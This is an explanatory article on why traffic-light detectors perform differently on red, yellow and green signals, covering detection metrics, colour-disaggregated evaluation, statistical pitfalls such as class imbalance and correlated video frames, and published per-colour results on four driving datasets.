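# Why object detectors miss some signal colours more than others, and how brightness and colour shift widens the gap

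## How a detector finds a traffic light and reads its colour

A traffic-light detector is a program that locates the traffic lights in a camera image and reports which colour each one shows. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems need one because few traffic lights broadcast their state by radio, so the camera is the main way to read it, as Polley, Polley and colleagues note in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (2025). Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have marked the lights by hand. Such a network can do well on one colour and badly on another. The difference in score between two sets of objects, such as red lights and green lights, is called a subgroup gap.

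A test in Karlsruhe found a large gap between red and green in some detectors. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) photographed a mobile traffic light of the kind used for one-way traffic at construction sites, and labelled 388 images with equal numbers of red and green. They used a portion of these images to test six detectors, all trained on the public Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset (BSTLD). YOLOv8x scored 0.853 out of 1 overall, but 0.995 on green and 0.711 on red. RT-DETR-X scored 0.973 on green and 0.232 on red, while YOLOv7 had almost no gap (0.996 and 0.997). Since all six detectors learned from the same images, the training images cannot fully explain the gap. However, the test covers only one type of lamp, and red is not always the weaker colour. *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* (2024) reports one configuration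 in which a detector found 89% of red lights and 81% of green ones.

The Karlsruhe scores are average precision, which falls both when a detector misses lights and when it reports lights that are not there. A red score of 0.711 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 71% of red lights.

### What a detector returns

The detector outputs a list of supposed objects, each with a rectangle around it (a bounding box), a class such as "red", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

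*VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020), a study from Bosch, explains the steps using a common design, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD). A convolutional network, which is a stack of learned image filters, first turns the picture into a grid of features, for example 38 by 38 cells with 512 numbers in each. Further layers shrink this into coarser grids that suit larger objects. For every cell of every grid, the network proposes several boxes of different proportions, each with a position, a width, a height, and separate scores for red, green, yellow, off and background. Several boxes usually cover the same lamp, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it.

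Other families of detectors work differently but output a list in the same form. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces their development from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which propose regions and then classify them, to one-pass detectors such as SSD and the YOLO series, and then to recent models, including YOLO26, that do not need non-maximum suppression. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) explains that YOLO26 trains one branch to predict many boxes per object and another to predict a single box, and that only the second runs after training.

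### When a report counts as correct

To score the list, an evaluator compares it with the ground-truth boxes, the rectangles and labels that human annotators gave the objects. The comparison rests on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

The usual requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5, which is strict for small lights. If the predicted box is the right size but sits s pixels too far to one side of a light that is w pixels wide, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). This is at least 0.5 only if s is no more than a third of w. Pavlitska and colleagues give an average box width of 35 pixels for one Californian dataset and 11 pixels for BSTLD. At those widths, the box can be off by almost 12 pixels sideways in the Californian dataset but less than 4 in BSTLD.

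To count as a true positive, a prediction must have a high enough IoU and the right class, as *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) explains. If a detector draws a perfect box around a red light but labels it "green", the red light counts as missed (a false negative), and the green class gains a false positive.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of real objects that it finds, TP/(TP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Accuracy is not useful here because it requires counting all the places where the detector correctly reported nothing, and nobody labels those, as *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) points out.

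Take a made-up test set with four red lights. The detector reports five red boxes, with these confidence scores:

| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | red light | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | red light | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | tail lamp of a car | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | red light | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | pedestrian sign | 3/5 | 3/4 |

The fourth red light never appears in the list. If the vehicle acts only on reports with a confidence of 0.5 or more, precision and recall are both 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.5. Real detectors show the same trade-off. In *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 increased the precision of one YOLOv5 model from 0.957 to 0.981 but cut its recall from 0.720 to 0.513. The number of red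 lights a detector misses therefore depends partly on the threshold.

Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, recall rises by a quarter three times, at precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 3/4), or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs of all classes. If the same detector found every green light without a false alarm, its green AP would be 1 and its mAP over the two colours would be about 0.84, close to the YOLOv8x figure from Karlsruhe, even though it would miss at least one in four red lights at every threshold.

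AP cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, so a green AP of 0.995 means that the detector missed practically no green lights. A low AP is harder to interpret, because RT-DETR-X, with 0.232 on red, may have missed most of the red lights or may have given false detections higher confidence than correct ones. AP also doesn't show the recall at the confidence threshold a car would use. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) follows the standard convention and counts every box with a confidence above 0.001, a threshold too low for any vehicle to drive on.

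mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At 0.95, a light 8.5 pixels wide allows a sideways error of about a fifth of a pixel, so mAP50-95 depends heavily on box placement and rather little on colour. Both measures give every class the same weight, however rare. *Small, but important* (Sanitz, Wilms and Frintrop, 2023) lists a baseline SSD on BSTLD with an AP of 0.550 for red, 0.410 for yellow, 0.680 for green and 0.000 for lights that are off. The mean is 0.410, but it rises to 0.600 when the classes are weighted by how often they occur. An overall score can therefore understate or overstate how well a detector performs on the common colours.

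### No light, or the wrong colour

A detector can miss a red light, or find it and report the wrong colour. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists locating lights and recognising their state as separate tasks, and some systems use a separate program for each.

Missing a light has different consequences from misreading its colour. A vehicle can use a map of the junctions to predict where a light should be. If it detects none there, it can assume red and slow down. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this point about a detector that mostly erred by missing lights, many of them far away, and seldom confused red and green. It suggests a separate requirement for how often a detector reads red as green, since the map doesn't offer the same protection when the detector confidently reports green.

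Wrong colours are the main error in some systems. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. When one of them, ORION, mentioned a red light at close range, it named the colour correctly in 54.0% of the steps and called the light green in nearly half. Alpamayo v1.5 was correct in 87.3%. These figures exclude lights that the model did not mention, so they measure only colour naming.

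In a conventional detector, uncertainty about a light's colour can also cause the detector to miss the light. If a pale lamp scores 0.4 for red and 0.4 for yellow, neither score reaches a threshold of 0.5, so the detector doesn't report the light to the vehicle.

So far, colour has been the class that the detector has to predict. It can also be an attribute that does not affect the class, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat or a car's paint. The detector then names no colour, so the only question is whether it finds dark coats, for example, as often as light ones. Standard evaluations do not report this, so somebody must first label the coats by colour. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of street obstacles, hints at how much varied appearance can matter. Six detectors found all 19 traffic barrels in the test images, while dustbins scored lowest of all classes despite having more than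 twice as many test examples. Dustbins vary in colour, but also in shape and framing, and the result does not separate the effects of the three.

### Hue, saturation and value

A camera image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. These numbers are awkward for describing colour because a change in lighting changes all three. In a photograph that Birchfield (2026) analyses in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the red and green numbers have a correlation of 0.954, mostly because of shading.

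HSV expresses the same information as hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. Saturation is the strength of the colour, from grey to vivid. Value is brightness, and equals the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. A lamp pixel with red 200, green 40 and blue 30 has a hue of about 4 degrees, a saturation of 0.85 and a value of 200. If the light halves, the numbers become 100, 20 and 15, so value drops to 100 but hue and saturation do not change. This no longer holds once a channel reaches the highest number it can record, which is called clipping. Birchfield demonstrates the benefit of HSV with a synthetic orange disk that is dark on one side. A fixed range of hue selects the whole disk, with an IoU of 1.000, while a fixed range of red, green and blue values misses the dark side and gets 0.710.

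Some systems read the lamp's colour with such a rule. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) uses one on a hue scale from 0 to 180 instead of 360. Red covers 0 to 25 and 160 to 180, since it lies on both sides of the point where the hue circle closes. Yellow covers 20 to 50 and green 50 to 95. Across 11,318 lights, the rule confused red and green in at most 1.34% of cases, but it recognised only 42% of yellow lights in one part of the data and 59% in another, as expected from the overlap between the red and yellow ranges. A wider yellow range caught more yellow lights but also misread many red lights as yellow. A neural detector has no explicit ranges and learns its own boundaries from its training examples.

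### When the test images differ from the training images

Those boundaries suit the training images. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images a detector is later given, and two kinds matter for signal colours. Here, x is the picture of a light and y is its true colour.

Under covariate shift, the mix of pictures, p(x), changes, while the right answer for any given picture, p(y | x), stays the same. In the Bosch data, for example, Gou and colleagues found that very bright red lights are more common among the test images than among the training images. These lights are still red, but the detector was trained on few of them.

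Under label shift, the frequency of each colour, p(y), changes, while the appearance of lights of each colour, p(x | y), stays the same. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), for example, the training images from a German dataset contain 20,936 red lights and 33,540 green ones, so 38% are red. The Californian training images contain 23,129 red and 14,681 green, so 61% are red, with yellow counted as red. A hypothetical detector that finds 95% of green lights and 75% of red ones in both places would find 87% of all lights with the German mix but 83% with the Californian one, even though its detection rate for each colour is unchanged. In practice, a move from Germany to California would also change the lamps, housings and cameras, so the two kinds of shift would occur together.

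### Four public datasets

Most of the published evidence comes from four collections of labelled driving images.

BSTLD, from the San Francisco Bay Area, has 13,427 images and about 24,000 lights, according to Bosch. The 5,093 training images have 15 different labels, while the 8,334 test images have only red, yellow, green and off. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives El Camino Real as the recording route, and the catalogue site Dataset Ninja places the test drive on University Avenue in Palo Alto. The test images are consecutive video frames at about 15 per second, so the whole test set covers some nine minutes of driving and shows the same lights repeatedly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the training and test sets differ markedly because they were split by location.

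The LISA dataset contains images taken in San Diego by day and by night. Dataset Ninja's *LISA Traffic Light Dataset* page lists 43,007 frames and 113,888 lights, labelled go, stop or warning, with some variants for arrows. Yellow lights are scarce, with 2,750 boxes labelled "warning" compared with 44,574 labelled "stop". Polley, Polley and colleagues add that many lights in LISA have no label. If a detector finds one of these, the detection counts as a false positive.

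The DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD) has about 40,000 images from 11 German cities. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* page lists more than 230,000 lights. The labelled states are red, yellow, green, off and red-yellow, which German signals show just before green. ATLAS, the newest of the four datasets, comes from Karlsruhe and has 33,044 images, 72,998 boxes and 25 combinations of state and symbol, which also include red-yellow.

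Most of these lights are tiny. The median width in BSTLD is about 8.5 pixels, DTLD has labels of 5 pixels or less, and the most common width in ATLAS is 4 pixels. An SSD grid of 38 by 38 cells divides a 1280 by 720 BSTLD image into cells about 34 pixels wide and 19 high, so a median light fills a quarter of the width of one cell. The lit lamp is perhaps a third of the housing, which leaves a few dozen pixels to tell red from yellow. Small size alone makes detection much worse. On BSTLD, the detector of Sanitz and colleagues reached an mAP of 0.679 for large lights and 0.061 for those that cover at most a ten-thousandth of the image, or roughly 92 pixels. A comparison of red with green can therefore be misleading if the red lights in a test set happen to be farther away.

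## Measuring performance by colour and brightness

To find out whether a detector performs worse on some lights than on others, researchers split the test lights into subgroups and score each one separately, a method called disaggregated evaluation. Some colours are so much rarer than others that a careless comparison can show a gap where none exists or hide a real one.

### Choosing the subgroups

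Performance is measured first by colour, using the annotators' labels. Lamp brightness, lamp size, and day or night also change how a light appears in the image, and a weakness may appear only in a combination such as bright red. But four states, three levels of brightness, three sizes and two times of day make 72 subgroups. Dataset Ninja counts 154 yellow boxes in the BSTLD test set, which would average fewer than nine per yellow subgroup. It is safer to score each attribute on its own and add only a few combinations, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

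Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) also had to choose how finely to label people in *FACET*, a benchmark of 32,000 images for testing whether vision models work equally well on different people. Finer labels represent more kinds of people, while coarser ones give larger groups and more reliable statistics. Gustafson and colleagues require at least 50 examples of each group when they compare how well a model classifies two groups.

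### Reading brightness and hue from the pixels

Datasets label the colour of a light but not its brightness, so a program has to measure it. Most of a bounding box shows dark housing, so an average over the whole box would mostly measure the housing. The colour rule in *AnchorReasoning* avoids this by taking only pixels inside the outline of the traffic light and keeping those with a value of at least 150 out of 255. If fewer than 10 remain, it uses every pixel inside the outline. It then accepts a colour only if at least 10 pixels, and at least 0.5% of those it considered, fall in that colour's range.

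The brightness cutoff of 150 works for naming a colour but distorts a measurement of brightness. When a lamp is too dim to pass it, the program includes the housing in the average, which makes the lamp appear even darker. The program could instead measure brightness as the median of the brightest tenth of the pixels in each outline. The same pixels can supply the hue, but the program has to average their hues as directions on the colour circle, because red lies on both sides of zero. An ordinary average of 5 and 355 degrees, which are both red, gives 180, which is cyan.

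Hue ranges also need checking for each type of lamp. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* (2024) found that pedestrian lights and vehicle lights differ in hue, possibly because of regional differences in design. Using ranges set for pedestrian lights, a program compared the shares of red and green pixels in each box and identified the colour correctly in 96.7% of cases on the study's video data.

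This procedure measures brightness in the image, which depends on the camera's exposure and processing as well as on the lamp. Bosch supplies BSTLD as both raw 12-bit and ordinary 8-bit images, and warns that the conversion to 8 bits can leave artefacts and unusual colours. The evaluator should therefore measure brightness in the version the detector receives, using the ground-truth box because a missed light has no predicted box. The evaluator should also set the limits between "dim", "medium" and "bright" before scoring, and use the same limits for every colour.

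### Matching boxes and scoring them

The usual matching requires both the right class and enough overlap, so it does not distinguish an object reported under the wrong class from one not reported at all. For example, *LFA* (2026), a study of how to recognise a driving detector's mistakes while it runs, counts both as missed.

To separate the two errors, the evaluator first matches the boxes without looking at colour. The program takes all predictions above the confidence threshold that the vehicle would use, starts with the most confident, and pairs each with an overlapping ground-truth box that is still free. If a detector draws both a red and a green box on one lamp, the more confident box counts. Two scores follow for each subgroup:

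location recall = lights found, in any colour / all lights in the subgroup

colour accuracy = found lights with the right colour / lights found

Location recall multiplied by colour accuracy gives the share of lights that the detector both finds and classifies correctly. Suppose a test set has 200 red lights. Detector A finds 180 of them and classifies 144 as red, so its location recall is 0.90 and its colour accuracy is 0.80. Detector B finds only 150 but also classifies 144 as red, which gives 0.75 and 0.96. Both products are 0.72. But A gives the wrong colour for 36 lights and B for 6, and a map of the junctions protects much less against a wrong colour than against a missed light. The evaluator should also list the wrong colours each detector gave, since classifying red as green is worse than classifying it as yellow.

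Colour accuracy covers only the lights the detector found, which tend to be nearer and clearer. Missing the difficult lights can therefore raise a detector's colour accuracy, so the figure means little without location recall.

The IoU threshold also affects the size of a gap. Gustafson and colleagues measured a detector's recall for people of different skin tones. Recall for the lightest and darkest tones differed by 1.9 percentage points at an IoU of 0.5 and by 4.6 at 0.75. At stricter thresholds, results also start to reflect how well human annotators agree. For *RipBench*, a benchmark for detecting rip currents, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) had two experts annotate 400 frames again without seeing the first labels. At least 95% of the matched pairs reached an IoU of 0.5, but only 52 to 68% reached 0.75. A traffic light has much sharper edges than a rip current, but if two annotators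 draw the same 8.5-pixel-wide box offset sideways by 1.5 pixels, the IoU is only 0.70, so 0.5 is the more sensible threshold for small lights.

AP for each colour comes last. It uses the ordinary matching by class and covers all confidence thresholds.

### Where false reports belong

When a detector predicts the colour of a signal, each false detection can be counted against the predicted colour. For example, mistaking a tail lamp for a red light lowers the precision for red. Precision cannot be calculated this way for subgroups that the detector does not predict, such as pedestrians grouped by coat colour. If the detector mistakes a bush for a pedestrian, the error cannot be assigned to any coat colour.

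Gustafson and colleagues give this as their main reason for using recall in FACET. Recall is calculated only from the real people in the images, whose attributes annotators have recorded. For classification, they add a second reason, that a group's score should not depend on how common the class is within the group. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which tests face detectors, and *RESFL* (2025), which covers person detection, also compare groups by recall.

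Judging by recall alone, however, favours detectors that report too much. The wider yellow range in *AnchorReasoning* roughly doubled yellow recall, from 0.42 to 0.87, but cut precision from 0.95 to 0.06. An evaluation by subgroup should therefore give the number of false reports, such as false reports per image, next to each recall. This has to be a count because a false-positive rate fails for the same reason as accuracy. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes a curve that plots recall against this count.

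Lamp brightness is a partial exception, since a program can measure it inside a false box as easily as inside a true one. The program can then calculate what share of the detector's bright red reports were correct. But a false box may contain something other than a traffic light, such as a bright tail lamp, so this share describes the detector's reports rather than the traffic lights themselves.

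Sorting false reports by cause also helps. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, by Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, separates badly placed or duplicate boxes from confusion with a similar class, another labelled object or the background. For one of the two detectors it examines, only 9% of the most confident false reports of animals came from the background, and most came from other animals. If most false yellow reports are red lights, the detector needs to read colour better. If most are street lamps, it needs more practice at telling traffic lights from other objects.

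### Why a rare colour gets a lower AP

Precision depends on how many lights of a colour the test set contains. With recall R, N lights and F false reports,

precision = R × N / (R × N + F)

If a detector finds 80% of both green and yellow lights and gives 40 false reports of each, its precision for each colour still depends on how many lights of that colour there are. With 1,000 green lights and 50 yellow ones, precision is 800/840, or 0.95, for green and 40/80, or 0.50, for yellow. This also affects AP, which averages precision, and the F2 score that Dumitriu and colleagues prefer for safety work, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. F2 would be 0.83 for green and 0.71 for yellow.

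The BSTLD test set is even more unequal, with about 49 green lights for every yellow one. The table combines Dataset Ninja's counts with two calculations for an imaginary detector that finds 80% of the lights in every state and reports 100 false detections of each state. The last column gives the range that would probably contain the detector's true recall if every box were an independent observation.

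| State | Boxes | Share | Precision | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 7,569 | 56.1% | 0.98 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Red | 5,321 | 39.4% | 0.98 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Off | 449 | 3.3% | 0.78 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Yellow | 154 | 1.1% | 0.55 | 0.73 to 0.86 |

(Dataset Ninja prints the shares of yellow and off as 0.01 and 0.03 in a column of percentages, but these are fractions.)

Hoiem and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with 742.8 for every class, roughly the average number of objects per class in their test images. The correction can reverse a ranking. One of their detectors had an AP of 0.410 for people (4,528 examples) and 0.204 for dining tables (206 examples). After the correction, people scored 0.214 and tables 0.346. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a review of the competition that supplied those images, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues adopted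 a similar correction and also concluded that people were harder to detect than the ordinary scores suggested.

*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses another correction, (AP − π)/(1 − π), where π is the share of positive cases. A model that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This works for a fixed list of cases such as crash reports, and would also work for a program that names the colour of lamps already cropped from the images. A detector can draw a box anywhere, so there is no fixed list of cases from which to calculate π.

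Corrected precision is useful for comparing colours, but it does not describe performance on the road. If a detector misreads 1% of the red lights in BSTLD as yellow, it makes 53 false yellow reports. If it also finds 80% of the 154 yellow lights, 30% of its yellow reports are wrong, even with no other mistakes. Red lights are also more common than yellow ones on the road, so the detector's precision in a vehicle would be roughly the uncorrected figure.

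### How much of a gap could be chance

A recall of 0.80 means less when it rests on 50 lights than on 1,000. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, shows how much less. With a measured recall p, a number of lights n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the detector finds 40 of 50 yellow lights, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 0.67 to 0.89. If it finds 800 of 1,000 green lights, the interval is 0.77 to 0.82. The difference between the two recalls has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, nearly all of it due to the small number of yellow lights. An evaluator using this test set could therefore overlook a real gap of 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin for yellow to 0.05 would take about 250 yellow lights.

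These calculations assume independent observations, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At the 15.6 frames per second of the BSTLD test set, a four-second yellow phase produces about 62 yellow boxes for one lamp. The 154 yellow boxes could therefore come from two or three yellow phases, or even from a single junction where several lamps change together. A detector that misses a lamp because of glare will probably miss it in most frames of the same phase, so the interval of 0.73 to 0.86 in the table is much too narrow.

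The cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole groups of related frames:

1. Group the boxes by video sequence or by intersection.
2. Draw groups at random, as many as the test set contains, and put each one back after drawing it. Some groups will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the recall for each colour, and the gap, from all boxes in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

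Red and green lights have to come from the same draw, because those at one intersection share the weather, the camera settings and often the time of day.

The correction can be large. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, resampling whole videos instead of single trials made intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. A 2.12-fold increase is equivalent to having less than a quarter as much data. Dumitriu and colleagues also resample videos instead of frames. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical images, resamples single images for its main intervals, then checks them by resampling the 273 video sequences that contain its 681 colonoscopy images. For traffic lights, the intersection is often the better unit to resample, since two drives past the same intersection show the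 same lamps against the same background.

The bootstrap also becomes unreliable with very few groups. *Prediction or Persistence?* does not use it for its smallest categories because too few videos contribute to them. The BSTLD test set is one continuous drive, so an evaluator would have to divide it by intersection. If only 3 of 20 intersections had yellow lights, about 4% of the draws would contain no yellow light, and the others would mostly repeat the same few phases. Stating how many separate yellow phases the test contains and how the detector did on each would be more honest.

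Resampling the test images doesn't show how much the result would change if the detector were retrained. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* addresses this by training each model three times from different random starting points and, for some intervals, resampling the runs as well as the images. Repeated training is probably most important for rare colours. On its results page for BSTLD, Bosch expects larger variation in the per-class scores because the classes are so unequal.

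### Reducing the gaps to one number

Readers want a single figure when there are many subgroups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists common measures, including the difference between the best and worst groups, their ratio, and several measures of spread. *RESFL* reports the difference and the ratio, and *WIDER-FAIR* reports the standard deviation. Another option is the recall of the worst subgroup. The table applies three of these measures to an invented detector and two attempts to improve it.

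| Detector | Red | Yellow | Green | Largest difference | Worst / best | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| First attempt | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Second attempt | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The first attempt scores much better on both difference and ratio, although it finds fewer lights of every colour than the original. Philosophers call achieving equality by making the better-off worse off "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that methods which enforce equal performance between groups often do this and so cause avoidable harm. It is hard to see what anyone gains when a car misses more green lights so that its recall for green matches its recall for red, even though some people value equality between human groups for its own sake. A report on a repair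 should therefore give the recall of every subgroup before and after, and count a smaller gap as progress only if the weaker subgroup improved.

Recall ratios can also understate differences when recall is high. If recall is 0.90 for red and 0.99 for green, the detector misses ten times as large a share of the red lights, but the recall ratio is 0.91, which suggests a small gap. The ratio of miss rates would be more informative there. A standard deviation can be small even when one subgroup does much worse than the rest. If nine subgroups have a recall of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.65, the standard deviation is only 0.09. The worst subgroup's recall does not show how performance varies among the others.

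Lum and colleagues found that all the measures on their list overstate the differences between groups when the groups are small. Chance pushes some groups' results up and others down, and the measures count that scatter as a gap. If a detector had a true recall of 0.80 in each of 12 subgroups of 50 lights, measured recall in the best and worst subgroups would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

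Bootstrapping the summary makes this worse, because resampling adds a second round of chance to the first. In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, 100 groups of 50 had the same true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for that variance missed zero in all 1,000 runs. After the researchers subtracted the expected effect of both rounds of chance, the interval contained zero in 99.7% of the runs. On census data, the ordinary method showed clear gaps in a model's recall across age groups and across racial groups, but the corrected method could not rule out equal recall in either case.

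Searching many subgroups for the best and the worst exaggerates the measured gap between them. An evaluator can avoid much of this by naming the comparison in advance, for example bright red against bright green, because the difference between two subgroups chosen beforehand is not biased in either direction.

### Errors that hide or invent a gap

The most common error is to publish only an overall score. On the results page for BSTLD, a large Faster R-CNN detector beats the small SSD on mAP, 0.43 to 0.41, and on the mean weighted by frequency, 0.65 to 0.60. But its AP for yellow is lower, at 0.33 against the SSD's 0.41. The test has so few yellow phases that this may be chance, but the overall scores would also hide a real decline. Yellow has so little weight in the weighted mean that its AP could drop from 0.41 to zero and change the result by only 0.005.

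Classes that do not occur in the test images cause a different distortion. Their AP is undefined because there is nothing to find, but a program may enter a zero. If a program averaged the SSD's four BSTLD scores over all 15 training labels, the SSD's mAP would fall from 0.41 to 0.11. The SSD's zero for lights that are off is a real failure, since the test contains 449 of them, but it belongs on a separate line if the question is about colours.

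Differences in lamp size can look like differences in colour. Hoiem and colleagues found that size predicted a detector's performance better than any other characteristic they examined. Across all of BSTLD, Dataset Ninja gives average heights of 28 pixels for green boxes, 25 for red and 23 for yellow. For example, a detector might find 90% of large lights and 50% of small ones, whatever their colour. If 80% of the green lights and 40% of the red ones are large, recall is 0.82 for green and 0.66 for red, a 16-point gap caused entirely by size. Comparing colours within each size class removes this gap, provided the classes use the same pixel limits for every colour. Hoiem and colleagues set their limits by percentile within each type of object. Doing the same for each colour would make a "small" green light larger than a "small" red one.

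In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain that even the best possible model usually scores differently on groups whose data differ, so unequal scores do not prove that something is wrong with the model. They recommend weighting the test examples to make the groups comparable and reporting the weighted scores alongside the ordinary ones. The same method can account for brightness differences between signal colours. Both scores matter here, because missing distant red lights is a problem whatever the cause.

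Wrong labels distort the scores for rare colours most. If annotators had marked 1% of BSTLD's red test lights as yellow, the test set would contain 207 "yellow" lights, 53 of them red, and a perfect detector would have a yellow recall of 0.74. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* found traffic lights with no label, and lights whose label changed between frames because annotators had worked on each image separately. Bosch used neighbouring frames to make its test labels more accurate, but some lamps labelled "off" were lit, because many signal lamps flicker too fast for the eye to notice and the camera sometimes catches them in a dark moment. Comparing each label with the hue of the lamp's pixels is an easy way to find suspicious labels, as long as a person makes the final decision. *AnchorReasoning* labelled all yellow lights by hand because its automatic rule was unreliable for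 that colour.

Finally, a test set cannot give a fair score if it has already been used to choose the detector. Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2017), in *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data*, saved a version of each detector every 1,000 steps over 80,000 training steps. They measured each version's recall on a LISA test sequence, chose the best one, and reported its score on the same sequence. Choosing the best of 80 versions favours those that were lucky on those images, and luck affects scores most in the smallest subgroups. Their best result, 90.49%, also pools all colours. Under the rules for the BSTLD results page, entrants should not compare versions on the test set. Dumitriu and colleagues chose their confidence thresholds on separate validation videos and fixed them before scoring the test set.

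## Which colours and tones are detected worse: published results

No signal colour is detected worst in every published test. Detectors do better on green than on red in most tests, but the order changes between datasets, and sometimes between two detectors tested on the same images. Results for yellow vary most, from the best of any colour in one large dataset to far behind the others in some tests on another. The evidence that detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often is weaker than its reputation suggests, while a pedestrian's size and what they wear at night make a large difference.

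### Six detectors on four datasets

*TLD-READY* is the broadest comparison of colours. Polley and colleagues trained two versions each of YOLOv7, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on BSTLD, LISA, DTLD and HDTLR, a private dataset from Karlsruhe, and scored the detectors on images not used in training. The smaller RT-DETR has no score on DTLD. Where a dataset labels arrows separately, the colour scores cover round lights only. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest AP among the detectors.

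| Dataset | Test images | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 8,334 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.42 to 0.88 |
| LISA | 3,348 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| DTLD | 12,453 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| HDTLR | 1,098 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

On BSTLD, all six detectors scored higher on green than on red, by 0.05 to 0.12. Yellow scores ranged from 0.42 with RT-DETR-X to 0.88 with YOLOv7x, which had the lowest scores on red and green. Every detector was scored on the same yellow boxes, so they do differ on these images. But the test has so few separate yellow phases that a single hard-to-detect lamp could account for much of the spread.

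On LISA, by contrast, yellow scored highest with all six detectors, 0.12 to 0.25 ahead of the next colour. Yellow is also by far the rarest of the three colours in that dataset, so a shortage of examples does not always make a colour hard to detect. Jayarathne, Samarakoon and colleagues (2022) point out in *DualCam*, a paper about another traffic-light dataset, that many of LISA's frames are nearly identical because they follow each other so closely. The high yellow score may therefore be partly luck, since a few well-placed lamps could determine it.

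On DTLD, all five detectors scored highest on green, with red 0.06 to 0.09 lower. Yellow scored the same as red in both versions of YOLOv7, slightly higher in YOLOv8, and 0.11 lower in RT-DETR-X. Polley and colleagues also scored DTLD with arrow lights included, ignoring the shape of the symbol. This lowered the mean over the three colours by 0.08 to 0.13 compared with round lights alone, about as much as the difference between red and green.

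On HDTLR, every detector scored lowest on red, or tied for lowest, but no red score fell below 0.92. Scores this high leave little room for a gap between colours. Polley and colleagues attribute the high scores to a small, easy test set in which the lights are close to the vehicle and fill large boxes.

Green lights were detected better than red in 18 of the 23 pairings of detector and dataset, equally well in two, and worse in three, all in LISA. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the 23 results come from only four sets of test images, and detectors tested on the same images are all affected by whatever makes those images easy or hard. The red and green lights in each set also differ in more than colour. In BSTLD, for example, the green boxes are larger, which favours green.

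On BSTLD, detectors did worst on lights that were off. The mAP over the four test classes equals, within rounding, the sum of the three colour APs divided by four, so the AP for lights that were off must have been close to zero with every detector, as it was for the SSD baseline.

### What happens on unfamiliar images

Polley and colleagues took their validation images for BSTLD and LISA from the official training images. Most detectors reached an mAP of up to 0.95 on these validation images, but none exceeded 0.65 on the separate test images.

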